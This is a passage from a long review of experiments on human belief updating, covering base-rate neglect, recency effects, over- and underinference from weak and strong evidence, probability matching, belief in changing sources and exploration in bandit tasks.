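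0.207 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … + 0.88ⁿ⁻¹)

For eight beads, the sum in brackets is 5.34 and the log odds are 1.10, a probability of 75%. The ideal agent's log odds are 8 × 0.405 = 3.24, a probability of 96%.

More beads of the same colour would bring the ideal agent arbitrarily close to certainty. The person's sum never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.88) = 8.33, so the log odds never exceed 1.72 and the belief never passes about 85%. This ceiling is due to *a*. Setting *b* = 1 would only raise it to 97%, while setting *a* = 1 would remove it, however small *b* was. Base-rate neglect therefore makes people too sure of the Green cab after one report, but keeps them from ever becoming sure when reports keep coming in.

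The sum also shows why recent evidence counts more. The latest bead has its full weight of 1, the one before it has 0.88, and the first of eight has 0.88⁷, or 0.41. Two people who see the same beads in opposite orders will disagree:

| Eight beads from a 60:40 box | Ideal agent | *a* = 0.88, *b* = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight blue | 96% | 75% |
| Five blue, then three green | 69% | 50% |
| Three green, then five blue | 69% | 63% |

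In the middle row, three late green beads wipe out the effect of five early blue ones.

How much a person changes their belief after seeing a bead also depends on what they already believe. Suppose they are 80% sure that the box is the mostly blue one. Another blue bead raises their confidence to 80.6%, while the ideal agent's would rise to 86%. A green bead lowers both to 73%. In this case, the person responds about as strongly as they should to contradicting evidence, but hardly at all to confirming evidence.

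Above the ceiling, confirming evidence lowers the belief. At 90%, one more blue bead leaves the person at 89.5%, because discounting the 90% lowers the belief more than the bead raises it. Griffin and Tversky had already recorded a similar effect in 1992. They told people that one of two hypotheses had a prior probability of 90% and described ten observations, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the correct hypothesis. When seven observations supported the favoured hypothesis and three opposed it, the median answer was 85%, while the correct answer was 98%.

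### Beads in mirror-image orders

Ashinoff and colleagues then tested these predictions on people. In each of 55 trials, participants saw two boxes of beads, one mostly blue and one mostly green, with the same degree of imbalance (51:49, 60:40 or 90:10). The computer picked one box at random, without showing which, and drew eight beads from it. Participants estimated the probability that it was a particular box before the first bead and after every bead, then said which box they thought it was. The beads stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Participants started with $10 and could lose $5 of it. The loss was more likely the further a randomly selected answer was from the correct probability.

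The experiment was new in controlling the order of the beads. Many sequences came in mirror-image pairs with the same number of majority beads, most of them early in one sequence and late in the other. The ideal agent reaches the same final probability for both. Earlier experiments had usually used short sequences or questions with no money at stake, which made it hard to check whether the size of the order effect was consistent with the size of base-rate neglect.

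The first study analysed data from 151 people recruited online. They finished more confident of the true box when the evidence for it came late, and this difference grew as the order became more lopsided. They also reacted less to a bead that agreed with what they already believed, as expected of someone with *a* below 1. Ashinoff and colleagues fitted ten versions of the weighted equation, and the best had one weight for the prior and a separate evidence weight for each of the three mixtures. The prior weight was below 1 for most people. People with lower prior weights tended to show stronger recency, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between the weight and the average difference within mirror-image pairs.

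That last correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weight and the order effect both come from the same answers. The order effect is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any model. The sample may also understate how far neglect can go, because the researchers excluded anyone whose answers fit a cruder rule better. Five of those excluded from the first study seemed to be responding only to the latest bead.

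A second study, with 116 people, replicated the main results and also tested whether the laboratory measure was related to beliefs outside the laboratory. The researchers first gave 512 people a questionnaire about unusual ideas, such as feeling that items in magazines or on television were meant specifically for them, and invited back mainly those with high or low scores. People with more unusual beliefs tended to have lower prior weights, but the rank correlation was modest, at −0.25. The first study had found no such link, although few of its participants had high scores.

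Ashinoff and colleagues favour the explanation that people discount their earlier conclusion because they hold the prior only imprecisely. After five beads, a person may feel fairly sure of blue without having an exact figure of 74% in mind. If so, it makes sense to rely on the prior less, just as the ideal agent relies less on an unreliable witness. Seeing the beads on the screen doesn't remove this imprecision, because it affects the conclusion people have drawn from the beads, not their memory of the colours.

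Unlike the weighted equation alone, the imprecision account predicts that people with a blurrier prior will both discount it more and answer less consistently when the same opening beads recur. Across all 267 participants, those with lower prior weights were less consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Simulations suggested that random answering by inattentive people would not have produced the low weights. People would also discount old beads if they suspected that the hidden box might change during the trial, as the next section discusses. The version of that explanation tested here doesn't predict the link with inconsistency, but others might. The imprecision account fits the answers about as well as the weighted equation because it reduces to the same equation, so the case for it rests mostly on the one correlation.

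Order can produce primacy as well as recency. Several experiments from the 1960s and 1970s found that the earliest signals in a sequence also count for more than those in the middle. A constant *a* below 1 can't produce that pattern. It fits better with the idea that people who have begun to favour one hypothesis interpret later evidence as supporting it. Benjamin notes that the usual experiment, which compares two opposite orders, shows only which effect is stronger, and that nobody seems to have designed one to measure both at once.

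### When a signal carries no information

If people lose some of their old belief with every update, then asking them to update on no evidence should make them less sure. Troutman and Shanteau tested this in 1977. After two white beads, people gave an average probability of 69.9% to the box that the beads favoured. The experimenter then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. In the weighted equation this corresponds to *a* = 0.84, close to the average from the draw-by-draw experiments. LaBella and Koehler ran a similar experiment in 2004, using beads of a colour equally common in both boxes, and found no such drop when people judged step by step.

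*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more abrupt effect. One group of participants had to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect. Others were details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty, and participants knew these probabilities. A second group solved the same problem with coloured balls from urns, where white balls were uninformative. A third group read the theft story with an explicit message that there was no new information in place of each uninformative detail.

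| After an uninformative signal | Story with details | Urn with white balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised their belief | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| Average size of revision (percentage points) | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Participants classed as resetting | 37% | 22% | 9% |

The ideal agent would never revise here. Many of the participants who did moved to exactly 50%, which means their *a* was zero for that step. In the story, they often did so even when the earlier clues strongly favored one suspect. An average weight slightly below 1 can therefore come either from losing a little confidence at every step or from keeping all of it at most steps and occasionally resetting to 50%. Resets after empty signals can't account for the recency in Ashinoff and colleagues' task, where every bead was informative, though only barely in the 51:49 boxes. But they suggest that individuals'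 beliefs change less smoothly than the simple equation implies. The comparison between the two story groups also helps to explain the conflicting older results, since participants' responses depended heavily on whether the empty signal looked like a clue.

### Weak and strong evidence

Conservatism depends on what evidence people see. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experiments using one chip or card from a symmetric pair of bags or decks had always made it at least 60% reliable. To include weaker evidence, they showed 500 people one card from one of two decks, with reliability ranging from barely above 50% to about 95%, and asked them to judge which deck it came from. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, numbers chosen to make the exact strength of a card hard to calculate.

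Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. A curve with two parameters describes the averages well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the log odds that the card adds. A card that justifies 95% confidence has a strength of 2.94, but people perceive it as 2.00 and answer about 88%. A card that justifies 51% leads them to answer about 52%. Perceived and actual strength are equal at a reliability of 64%. In the weighted equation, *b* is therefore above 1 for cards weaker than this and below 1 for stronger ones. The error for very weak cards is tiny in percentage points and would matter mainly to someone who sees a great many of them.

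Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way a card points but have only a rough idea of how strongly. A sensible person with a rough estimate adjusts it towards a typical strength, which makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. If that is right, the effect should be larger in people with poorer estimates. It was larger in people who had less practice at the task, in those who scored worse on a short reasoning test and, in a follow-up, in those who said they were less certain of their answers. The follow-up also used priors of one quarter, one third and one half, and participants showed the same pattern along with modest base-rate neglect.

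The researchers also looked for the effect where nobody states the odds. They asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chances of winning before and after a basket. A basket is weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the fourth. The fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, with the switch coming in the third quarter. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options showed a similar pattern, moving too much long before the outcome and too little close to it, although prices reflect more than beliefs.

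The finding that people are conservative partly reflects the use of bags of chips that were 70% one colour. Griffin and Tversky's 1992 experiments gave an early sign of this. When the two possible rates of a signal were 60% and 25%, people who saw 8 such signals out of 12 gave a median probability of 70% that the rate was 60%, far below the correct 98%. When the possible rates were 60% and 50%, the same sample led to a median of 66%, slightly above the correct 64%. The direction of the error also depends on the question people are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that the same people underreacted when they inferred a hidden state from a signal and overreacted when they used the signal to revise a forecast.

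### Counts instead of percentages

The cab problem is much easier in whole numbers. Of 100 cabs, 15 are Green and 85 are Blue. The witness would correctly call 12 of the Green cabs Green and mistake 17 of the Blue cabs for Green. Of the 29 cabs the witness calls Green, 12 (41%) are Green. These counts, called natural frequencies, already include the base rate because there are so many more Blue cabs to mistake for Green, so the solver doesn't have to remember to multiply by it.

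In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage compared natural frequencies with probabilities, using the cab problem and others like it. People reasoned in line with Bayes' rule 46% of the time with frequencies and 16% of the time with probabilities. Later tests confirmed the advantage but found lower success rates. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs put the averages at about 24% and 4%. Benjamin cites an earlier review by Barbey and Sloman, which similarly concluded that frequencies weaken base-rate neglect without eliminating it. Some of the neglect therefore comes from difficulty with the arithmetic of percentages.

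In most of these problems, the condition is also rare and the test fairly accurate, which is when ignoring the base rate causes the largest errors. Shavit points to a 2022 study by Stengård, Juslin, Hahn and van den Berg that covered a much wider range of base rates and accuracies. It found neglect there too, but people were sharply divided. One group almost ignored the base rate and another used it almost fully, so an average weight of one half could describe hardly anyone.

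### Learning from feedback

Base-rate neglect might wear off outside the laboratory, where people often find out whether they were right. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with the numbers of the cab problem in a new setting. Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test identifies successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, students considered a new project, stated the probability of success after a positive and after a negative test, and then learned whether the project was a success. A record of all past results stayed on the screen.

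In a group of 64 students who were told the base rate and the accuracy of a test, 56% ignored the base rate completely in the first round, and the average estimate after a positive test was 64%. By round 200 the average had fallen to 54%, still well above the correct 41%. Another 64 students went through the same 200 rounds without this information and learned only from the results. Their average finished closer to the correct answer, at 46%. When the students who had initially ignored the base rate were excluded, the two groups finished about the same.

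So the information that would have let people solve the problem at once made them slower to learn the answer. Further versions of the experiment suggest two reasons:

- **Confidence.** When the experimenters told people after the first round that their answer was wrong, the average fell to 43% by the end.
- **Attention.** When people could fix their answers and stop looking at results, only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds. Among those who didn't know them, 94% did.

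A running table of how often projects had succeeded after each test result brought the averages down to 44% with the numbers and 41% without them. People could learn from the record, but many saw no reason to consult it.

Feedback can improve people's answers without teaching them to update correctly. In 1975 Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct probability after each of 60 chip problems, and the conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. They then gave the same people a new kind of problem that beginners tend to get right, and the trained participants overshot because they had learned to give more extreme answers. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, studied a simpler rule, that a positive signal should raise a belief and a negative one should lower it. Most people broke this rule at first and came to follow it after feedback. When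 the numbers in the problem changed, only half of those who had learned the rule still followed it.

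## Predicting repeated events: probability matching and belief in change

People who have learned a probability from feedback still have to decide how to use it. In the simplest test, a green or a red light comes on in each trial, and the participant tries to predict which, usually for a few cents per correct answer. Green comes on 70% of the time and red 30%, regardless of earlier outcomes. The ideal agent doesn't need to explore, because it sees the outcome whatever it predicts. Once it believes that green is more likely, it predicts green every time and is right on 70% of trials. Psychologists call this policy maximizing.

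Many people instead predict green on about 70% of trials and red on about 30%, a pattern known as probability matching. They are right when prediction and outcome are both green (0.7 × 0.7) or both red (0.3 × 0.3), which adds up to 58% of trials. In general, someone who predicts green on a share *q* of trials, without being able to foresee the outcomes, has an accuracy of

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

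Accuracy rises steadily with *q*, so no mixture does as well as predicting green every time. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, point out that each red prediction violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a person should not accept a lower chance of a prize when a higher chance of the same prize is available. Because both bets pay the same, even an unusual attitude to money can't justify predicting red. However, the mistake costs only 72 cents on average over 300 trials at two cents per correct prediction, since maximizing earns $4.20 and matching earns $3.48.

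### How often people match

*Is probability matching smart?* (West and Stanovich, 2003) reports three experiments with 1,557 university students, most of whom did not maximize. People also fail to maximize when they know all the odds. Rubinstein (2002) described to students a deck with more green cards than any other colour, from which someone drew five cards at random and sealed them in envelopes. The students guessed the colour in each envelope. The best answer is green five times, but only 42% of one class and 38% of another gave it. About 30% chose a mixture that resembled the deck, with two greens and one card of each other colour.

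In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) gave people large payments, regular feedback and long practice to make the right policy easier to find. After every 50 trials, participants saw their own success rate next to the rate an optimal strategy would have achieved. The researchers counted people as maximizers if they chose the better option at least 50 times in a row. Six of 16 participants did so in an experiment with 300 trials, and 8 of 12 did in one with 1,800 trials. Payments, feedback and practice all contributed to maximizing, and Shanks and colleagues took the results as support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James find it more striking that so many people needed hundreds of trials, and repeated reminders that a better strategy existed, to find such a simple rule.

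The comparison between the two experiments probably overstates the effect of practice. Someone who chose the better option on a random 90% of trials would have about a 13% chance of choosing it 50 times in a row within 300 trials, but about a 60% chance within 1,800. Some of the eight may therefore have met the criterion without adopting the policy.

People maximize more often when they get feedback, even if it gives them no information they need. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012), in *Probability matching in risky choice*, had 100 students predict 300 rolls of a simulated ten-sided die with seven sides of one colour and three of another. Half saw the result of each roll. By the last 50 rolls, those who saw results chose the likelier colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not.

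The researchers also asked some participants beforehand whether predicting ten greens or seven greens and three reds would win more money in ten rolls. Asking this raised the share of predictions for the likelier colour from 77% to 83% in the first 50 rolls, but had no clear effect by the end. In a shorter experiment with a real die, about 64% of the people who answered the question chose ten greens, the correct answer, but even they then predicted green fewer than nine times in ten on average.

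The effect of money is less clear. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) ran a version in which participants who chose wrongly saw the correct answer, selected it and were still paid. Every strategy then earned the same amount, yet people chose much as they did when mistakes cost them money. The payments were only one or two cents a trial, so larger stakes, like those Shanks and colleagues used, could still matter.

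### Group averages and individuals

When one outcome has a 70% chance of occurring, a group can predict it close to 70% of the time on average without anyone matching. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, gave 84 young adults 300 trials in which the two sides had probabilities of 70% and 30%. In the last 100 trials, participants chose the likelier side 77% of the time on average. That average could come from every participant choosing it 77% of the time, or from just under a quarter maximizing by always choosing it and the rest matching by choosing it 70% of the time.

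Saldana and colleagues looked at individuals. In their longest experiment with people, 39 participants made 480 choices between two shapes, which paid with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Another 39 chose among three shapes, with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. The researchers classified each person by the last 60 choices:

| Behaviour in the last 60 choices | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
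| Maximizing | 13 | 26 |
| Between matching and maximizing | 8 | 6 |
| Matching | 11 | 2 |
| Choosing at random | 6 | 5 |
| Matching or random, unclear which | 1 | 0 |

With two options, a third of the participants maximized and just over a quarter matched. In a version half as long, 5 of 20 maximized, so doubling the practice made little difference. These categories are rough because 60 choices allow a lot of chance variation. Anyone who chose the better shape between about 57% and 81% of the time was compatible with matching, even someone whose true rate was a steady 75%.

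Matching therefore describes people's choices, and they can match without aiming for 70%. For example, someone who always predicts whatever came up last will predict green on 70% of trials, because green came up on 70% of the trials before. In this task, that rule is the same as win-stay lose-shift, in which people repeat a prediction after a success and change it after a failure.

### A quick answer or a search for patterns

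Koehler and James argue that matching is the first answer that comes to mind. Told that a die has seven green sides and three red ones, most people immediately expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. That expectation is sensible, but they go wrong by turning it into a list of predictions. In one of their experiments, people looked at ten pairs of cups and guessed which cup in each pair hid a coin. When later asked which of the two strategies would earn more, more than 40% of those who had matched picked maximizing, which they had apparently never considered before.

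If matching comes from expectations about a whole sequence, it should be rarer when the trials don't feel like a sequence. Koehler and James tested this with ten bets that each had a 70% and a 30% outcome. Some people played the same game ten times, and others played ten different games using devices such as a die, a wheel of fortune and a bingo cage. Strict matching fell from 38% of participants with the repeated game to 3% with the different ones, while maximizing rose from 44% to 70%. Encouraging people to think harder also increases maximizing. When experimenters presented a version of Rubinstein's card problem as a test of statistical competence and asked people to reconsider their answers, 43% maximized, compared with 15% of those told it was a lottery.

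Another explanation is that people match because they are looking for a pattern. Sequences in which every event is independent are rare outside casinos and laboratories, and someone who found a real pattern could be right more than 70% of the time. Anyone who predicted a patterned sequence perfectly would also say green exactly as often as green occurred. In 2008, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler tested this idea with a task whose outcomes were random in the first half and followed a pattern in the second. People who had matched in the first half exploited the pattern better than people who had maximized. In other research, participants maximized more when a random sequence was changed to alternate more often, which made it look more random but actually made it less so.

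In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) accept that matchers look for patterns, but doubt that looking makes them match. A person could predict the more common color every time while watching for a pattern, and change strategy only after finding one. Koehler and James also removed the opportunity to search. They told some participants only that 40 draws from a bag had produced 30 green marbles and 10 red, and asked how many of the next 20 draws they wanted to call green. Pattern search can't explain these participants' answers, because they neither saw nor predicted a sequence, yet they matched as often as people who watched each marble and predicted one at a time.

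Saldana and colleagues' results fit the pattern-search explanation better. A third option makes patterns harder to remember and find, and twice as many people maximized with three options as with two. If matching were an effortless default, a harder task should have produced more of it. The researchers also tested 20 Guinea baboons, which worked for wheat pellets. By the end, all 20 chose the better shape almost every time, with two options and with three. Earlier experiments had found that monkeys and young children often maximize too, which suggests that maximizing doesn't require reasoning about expected value.

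This is good evidence against the claim that people always match unless they reason their way out of it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that matching is people's quick answer when the odds are stated. The baboons learned by reward over 2,400 trials and could not be given a description of a die. Saldana and colleagues also worded their instructions to make people think about one trial at a time, which Koehler and James had already found to reduce matching. If matching is the effortless response, a distracting second task should increase it, but one experiment found less matching under distraction and later ones found no difference.

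Another account is evolutionary, though Saldana and colleagues reject it for these tasks. Suppose one choice lets animals reproduce in 70% of seasons and the other lets them reproduce in the remaining 30%. A population in which every animal makes the first choice dies out in the first bad season, so a mixed population survives longer. But a wrong prediction in the laboratory costs a few cents and doesn't affect anyone else, and the account doesn't explain why a third option should make people maximize.

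### Exploration and recency

Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much several causes contribute at once. In their model, a person remembers the last *k* outcomes and keeps a score for each option after each possible history of that length. If *k* is zero, the person isn't looking for patterns and keeps only one score per option. After an outcome, the scores change as follows:

score after this history = *A* × *ρ* × old score + 1 if the option was correct, or + 0 if it was not

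Scores for histories that did not occur shrink by the factor *A* alone. A value of *A* below 1 represents forgetting, and a value of *ρ* below 1 represents recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight. The model then chooses option 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*θ* × (score 1 − score 0)])

where a low *θ* means more random choice. The typical values were 0.99 for *A*, 0.96 for *ρ* and 0.23 for *θ*. For a person with these values who ignores patterns, the scores keep about 95% of their size from one trial to the next, so the likelier option's lead settles around 0.4 / (1 − 0.95) = 8 points. With that lead, the model chooses it 86% of the time. It never estimates a probability, let alone tries to match one.

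The model estimated that 85% of participants searched for patterns, nearly all of them using just the last one or two outcomes. To see how much each tendency mattered, the researchers simulated people without it:

| Simulated participants | Likelier option chosen in the last 100 trials |
|---|---|
| As fitted | 76% |
| Without pattern search | 82% |
| Without recency | 89% |
| Without exploration | 94% |

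The effects of the three tendencies overlap, so these differences can't be added up to explain the total error. Removing the tendencies one at a time adds 6, 13 and 18 percentage points, a total of 37, but the fitted model is only 24 points short of maximizing. For example, recency keeps the scores close together, which makes random choice more harmful.

"Exploration" is also too strong a term for what the model represents as randomness. Participants saw which side had won even when they had chosen the other, so a random choice taught them nothing extra. A person who deliberately predicted red now and then to match the proportion of red outcomes would also have a low *θ*. The simulations therefore show that unexplained variability matters more than the search for patterns, but they do not show why people's choices vary.

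Participants' early choices suggest that the quick answer and learning from reward both influence choices, but at different times. In the first 100 trials, people became more likely to choose the common outcome for three trials after a rare one, then less likely on the fourth, as if another rare outcome were due. An outcome with a 30% chance would come every three or four trials if it were evenly spaced. The fitted model did not reproduce this dip, which had disappeared by the last 100 trials. Newell and colleagues saw a similar order, with a hint about strategy helping at first and feedback helping later.

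### What people believe about the source

In *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*, Green, Benson and colleagues (2010) trace probability matching to people's beliefs about how the outcomes arise. The experimenter knows that the source is random and its odds are fixed, but a participant who has only seen lights on a screen may reasonably suspect that the outcomes depend on one another or that the odds will change.

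This account predicts that people will maximize once they understand the source, and to some extent they do. In several experiments, participants maximized more after being told or shown that the sequence was random. West and Stanovich found that matchers were more likely than maximizers to endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a long run of one outcome makes the other more likely.

But a mistaken model of the source can't account for all matching. In the real-die experiment by Newell and colleagues, students watched the experimenter roll the same die 50 times and could see that it had seven green sides and three red. Without the hint, they still predicted green only 7.9 times in ten on average. Some may have believed the die was random but not that this limited how well they could predict it. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently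 random events* reports that people who happened to guess coin flips well expected to guess later flips better. People who only flipped a coin and watched the result showed no such effect.

### A learner that expects change

The dynamic belief model formalizes, in Bayesian terms, the suspicion that the odds may change. Yu and Cohen (2008) developed it in *Sequential effects* to explain a pattern in simple reaction tasks. People respond faster and more accurately when a stimulus continues a recent run of repetitions or alternations, and more slowly when it breaks one, even if the sequence is random and the run has no predictive value.

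The model tracks *γ*, the probability that the next stimulus will repeat the last one. It assumes that before each trial *γ* stays the same with probability *α*, and otherwise takes a fresh value from a fixed starting distribution, *p*₀. Each trial then involves two steps:

belief before trial *t*: *p*ₜ(*γ*) = *α* × *q*ₜ₋₁(*γ*) + (1 − *α*) × *p*₀(*γ*)

belief after trial *t*: *q*ₜ(*γ*) ∝ P(*x*ₜ | *γ*) × *p*ₜ(*γ*)

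*x*ₜ is what happened on the trial, a repetition or an alternation, and *q* is the posterior. The first line moves the belief part of the way back to where it started, because the old evidence may no longer apply. The second line is ordinary Bayesian updating.

Suppose *α* is 0.8 and the starting distribution is uniform. After one repetition, the posterior mean is 0.667. Allowing for a possible change, the model predicts another repetition with probability 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.633. Further repetitions raise this to 0.69, 0.72 and 0.74.

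A learner that sets *α* to 1, and so assumes that *γ* never changes, also reacts to streaks at first, but its reactions shrink with experience. After 100 trials in which repetitions and alternations take turns, ending with an alternation, a streak of four repetitions raises its estimated probability of another repetition only from 50% to 52%, because the estimate is based on over 100 observations. The dynamic model's estimate rises from 45% to 69%, because it discounts most of the older trials. The dynamic model therefore never stops reacting to streaks, and neither do people. If the source is random, the correct probability is 50% throughout.

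In practice the model behaves much like a running average in which old events fade at a constant rate. Wilder, Jones and Mozer extended it in 2009 to track how often each stimulus occurs as well as how often stimuli repeat. Researchers have also fitted a version to people's choices in bandit tasks, where it tracks reward rates.

If people apply the same reasoning to the green and red lights, they will sometimes predict red after a few recent reds. A person who predicts whichever colour came last will predict green 70% of the time. One who follows the majority of the last three outcomes will predict green 78% of the time, and one who uses the last five will do so 84% of the time. A Bayesian learner with a strong enough belief in change could therefore come close to probability matching while always predicting the colour that seemed more likely at the time.

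People could also favour recent outcomes without believing in change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* proposes that people let old evidence fade because remembering it well enough to keep precise beliefs takes effort. Win-stay lose-shift is the extreme case, in which precision takes a great deal of effort. Both this account and belief in change predict that people will give recent outcomes too much weight in a fixed task. The predictions should differ when experimenters convince people that the source is fixed, because people then have no reason to expect change, but remembering old evidence still takes effort.

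### When the source really changes

Belief in change is useful if the source does change, provided that people react by the right amount. Consider a reversal task, in which one option pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the two occasionally swap. An unrewarded choice may be bad luck or the first sign of a swap. For an ideal agent that has just had a long run of rewards, the number of failures in a row that justifies switching depends on how often swaps occur:

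| Chance of a swap before each trial | Belief that the old option is still better after one failure | Failures needed before switching |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 3 |
| 10% | 64% | 2 |
| 20% | 49% | 1 |

The second column includes the chance that the options swap again before the next choice. The same failure calls for quite different reactions depending on how stable the system is and how reliable its signals are, so the ideal agent has to know both.

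Cade Massey and George Wu proposed in 2005 that people pay too much attention to the signal and too little to the system that produces it, a tendency they called system neglect. Their participants saw a series of red and blue balls from a source that began in one state and might shift to another, and judged how likely it was to have shifted. The participants knew the chance of a shift and the mix of colours in each state. They overreacted when shifts were rare and the balls were weak evidence, and underreacted when shifts were common and the balls were strong evidence.

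When the first ball drawn is blue, the correct probability of a shift depends heavily on the settings. If there is a 2% chance of a shift and blue is 60% likely after it and 40% likely before it, the odds of a shift are (0.02/0.98) × (0.6/0.4), a probability of 3%. If the chance of a shift is 20% and blue is 90% likely after it and 10% likely before it, the odds are (0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.1), a probability of 69%. Someone who adjusts only partly to these settings will give answers that are too close together, too high in the first case and too low in the second. Augenblick and colleagues found the same compression with single cards. The light-prediction task is an extreme case of a stable, noisy system, because its odds never change and any one outcome gives little information about them. System neglect would therefore lead people to overreact to the latest lights.

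Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested people in two reversal tasks in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*. In the easier task, the correct option was always rewarded and the other never was, so one failure proved that the options had swapped. Win-stay lose-shift is optimal here, although it merely produces probability matching when the source is 70:30. The 32 participants switched after 96% of failures, while three macaques switched after 71%.

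The harder task used the 75% and 25% rates, and 37 people completed 111 sessions. Among rules that switch after a set number of consecutive failures, switching after two was best. That rule would have chosen the better option on 73.9% of trials, while people chose it on 71.6%. The gap of 2.3 percentage points is statistically reliable but small, and means people earned roughly one fewer reward in every 90 trials. People did worse than the rule in the last two trials before a swap and better than it on the second trial after one. This pattern would be expected if they sometimes switched after a single failure, which loses rewards while the options are stable and gains some when they have just changed.

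The 73.9% benchmark is not the Bayesian optimum, because its rule counts failures but ignores how many rewards came before them. An ideal agent would use the whole sequence, so the true gap may be larger. In a second group, with 114 records, people chose the better option on 64.1% of trials and the benchmark rule did so on 65.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People come much closer to the benchmark in these tasks than matchers come to maximizing, probably in part because these tasks require reacting to recent outcomes.

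### Matching outcomes and Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, one of the shortcuts for bandit tasks, also chooses each option with a certain probability, and researchers sometimes call it probability matching as well. The probability it uses is the chance that an option is the best one, not how often the option succeeds. For the two lights, the rule would draw a possible rate for green from the posterior and predict green if the rate was above one half. With a uniform prior, it soon stops predicting red:

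| Outcomes so far | Matching predicts green | Thompson sampling predicts green |
|---|---|---|
| 7 green, 3 red | 70% | 89% |
| 28 green, 12 red | 70% | 99% |
| 70 green, 30 red | 70% | over 99.9% |

Someone who still predicts red on 30% of trials after 100 outcomes is therefore not using Thompson sampling, unless they think the odds may have changed. Thompson sampling also isn't optimal in this task, because people see every outcome whatever they predict, so occasionally predicting red gains them nothing. It makes more sense in a bandit task, where exploring can improve later choices.

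The matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found in animals, relates how often an animal chooses an option to how much of its reward comes from that option. It differs from probability matching, and Newell and colleagues note that following it in the prediction task eventually leads to maximizing.

People may also choose among hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) played a short noise and showed a flash at the same time, from the same place or different places, and asked people to locate both. Where the noise seems to come from depends on whether it shares a source with the flash. If separate sources are 70% likely, a person could always assume separate sources, average the two possible locations using weights of 70% and 30%, or match the probabilities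 by assuming separate sources on 70% of such trials and a shared source on the rest.

Of the 110 people whose answers clearly favoured one strategy, 82 fitted the last description best, 18 fitted averaging and 10 fitted always using the more likely hypothesis. That strategy of the 82 is closer to Thompson sampling than to matching the lights, because the proportions follow the person's current uncertainty. But the answers don't show that people pick hypotheses at random, because a person who always compared the probability of a shared source with a cut-off would give the same pattern if the cut-off was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on each trial.

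## Exploring unknown options and exploiting known ones

In a bandit task, unlike the light-prediction task, people see only the result of the option they chose, so each choice also determines what they learn. In experiments that compare people with the computed optimum, people consistently earn more than they would by choosing at random but less than the ideal agent. Researchers disagree about whether people explore too much or too little, partly because they count different things as exploring.

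### Between chance and the optimum

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, 451 volunteers each played 20 games, making fifteen choices among four options in each game. The reward rates were the same for everyone, but the order of the games differed. The screen showed the successes and failures on each option so far, so nobody had to remember them. The distribution of the volunteers' average rewards lay between those of simulated random players and simulated ideal agents, but overlapped considerably with both. Luck accounts for some of the overlap, since chance typically shifts a player's average by about three percentage points over 300 choices at a reward rate near one half.

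A low score can come from one early mistake that ruins the rest of a game, or from many small mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues separated the two with a yoked comparison. At each choice, they used the player's successes and failures so far to work out what the ideal agent would choose, and credited the agent with the expected reward from that choice. For the next choice, they went back to the player's own record. Suppose a player has three successes and one failure on A and two failures on B, and tries B again. The yoked score includes the expected reward from A, the ideal choice, but the next comparison starts from a record that includes the new result from B.

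The yoked scores were very similar to those of an ideal agent playing its own games. If early mistakes had ruined the players' later chances, the yoked scores would have been low too, because the ideal agent would have inherited the same poor positions. The players evidently kept reaching positions from which they could still do well, and then chose badly on many separate occasions. The comparison slightly favors the yoked agent, which benefits from everything the player learned from poor options without those choices lowering its score. Even a player who explored far too much would therefore produce a high yoked score.

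To find out what the players were doing instead, Steyvers and colleagues compared four strategies:

- **Guessing** picks any option with equal probability.
- **Win-stay lose-shift** repeats a choice after a success and moves to a random other option after a failure, apart from occasional slips.
- **Success counting** usually picks the option with the highest expected rate so far and ignores how many choices remain, which makes it a form of myopic choice.
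- **The optimal policy** allows for slips and for whatever prior best fits the player.

Win-stay lose-shift best described about half of the players. The rest were split fairly evenly between success counting and the optimal policy, and very few seemed to be guessing. Players whose choices fitted the optimal policy well tended to score higher on intelligence tests, but the correlations were only about 0.15. The rewards players earned were not reliably related to intelligence.

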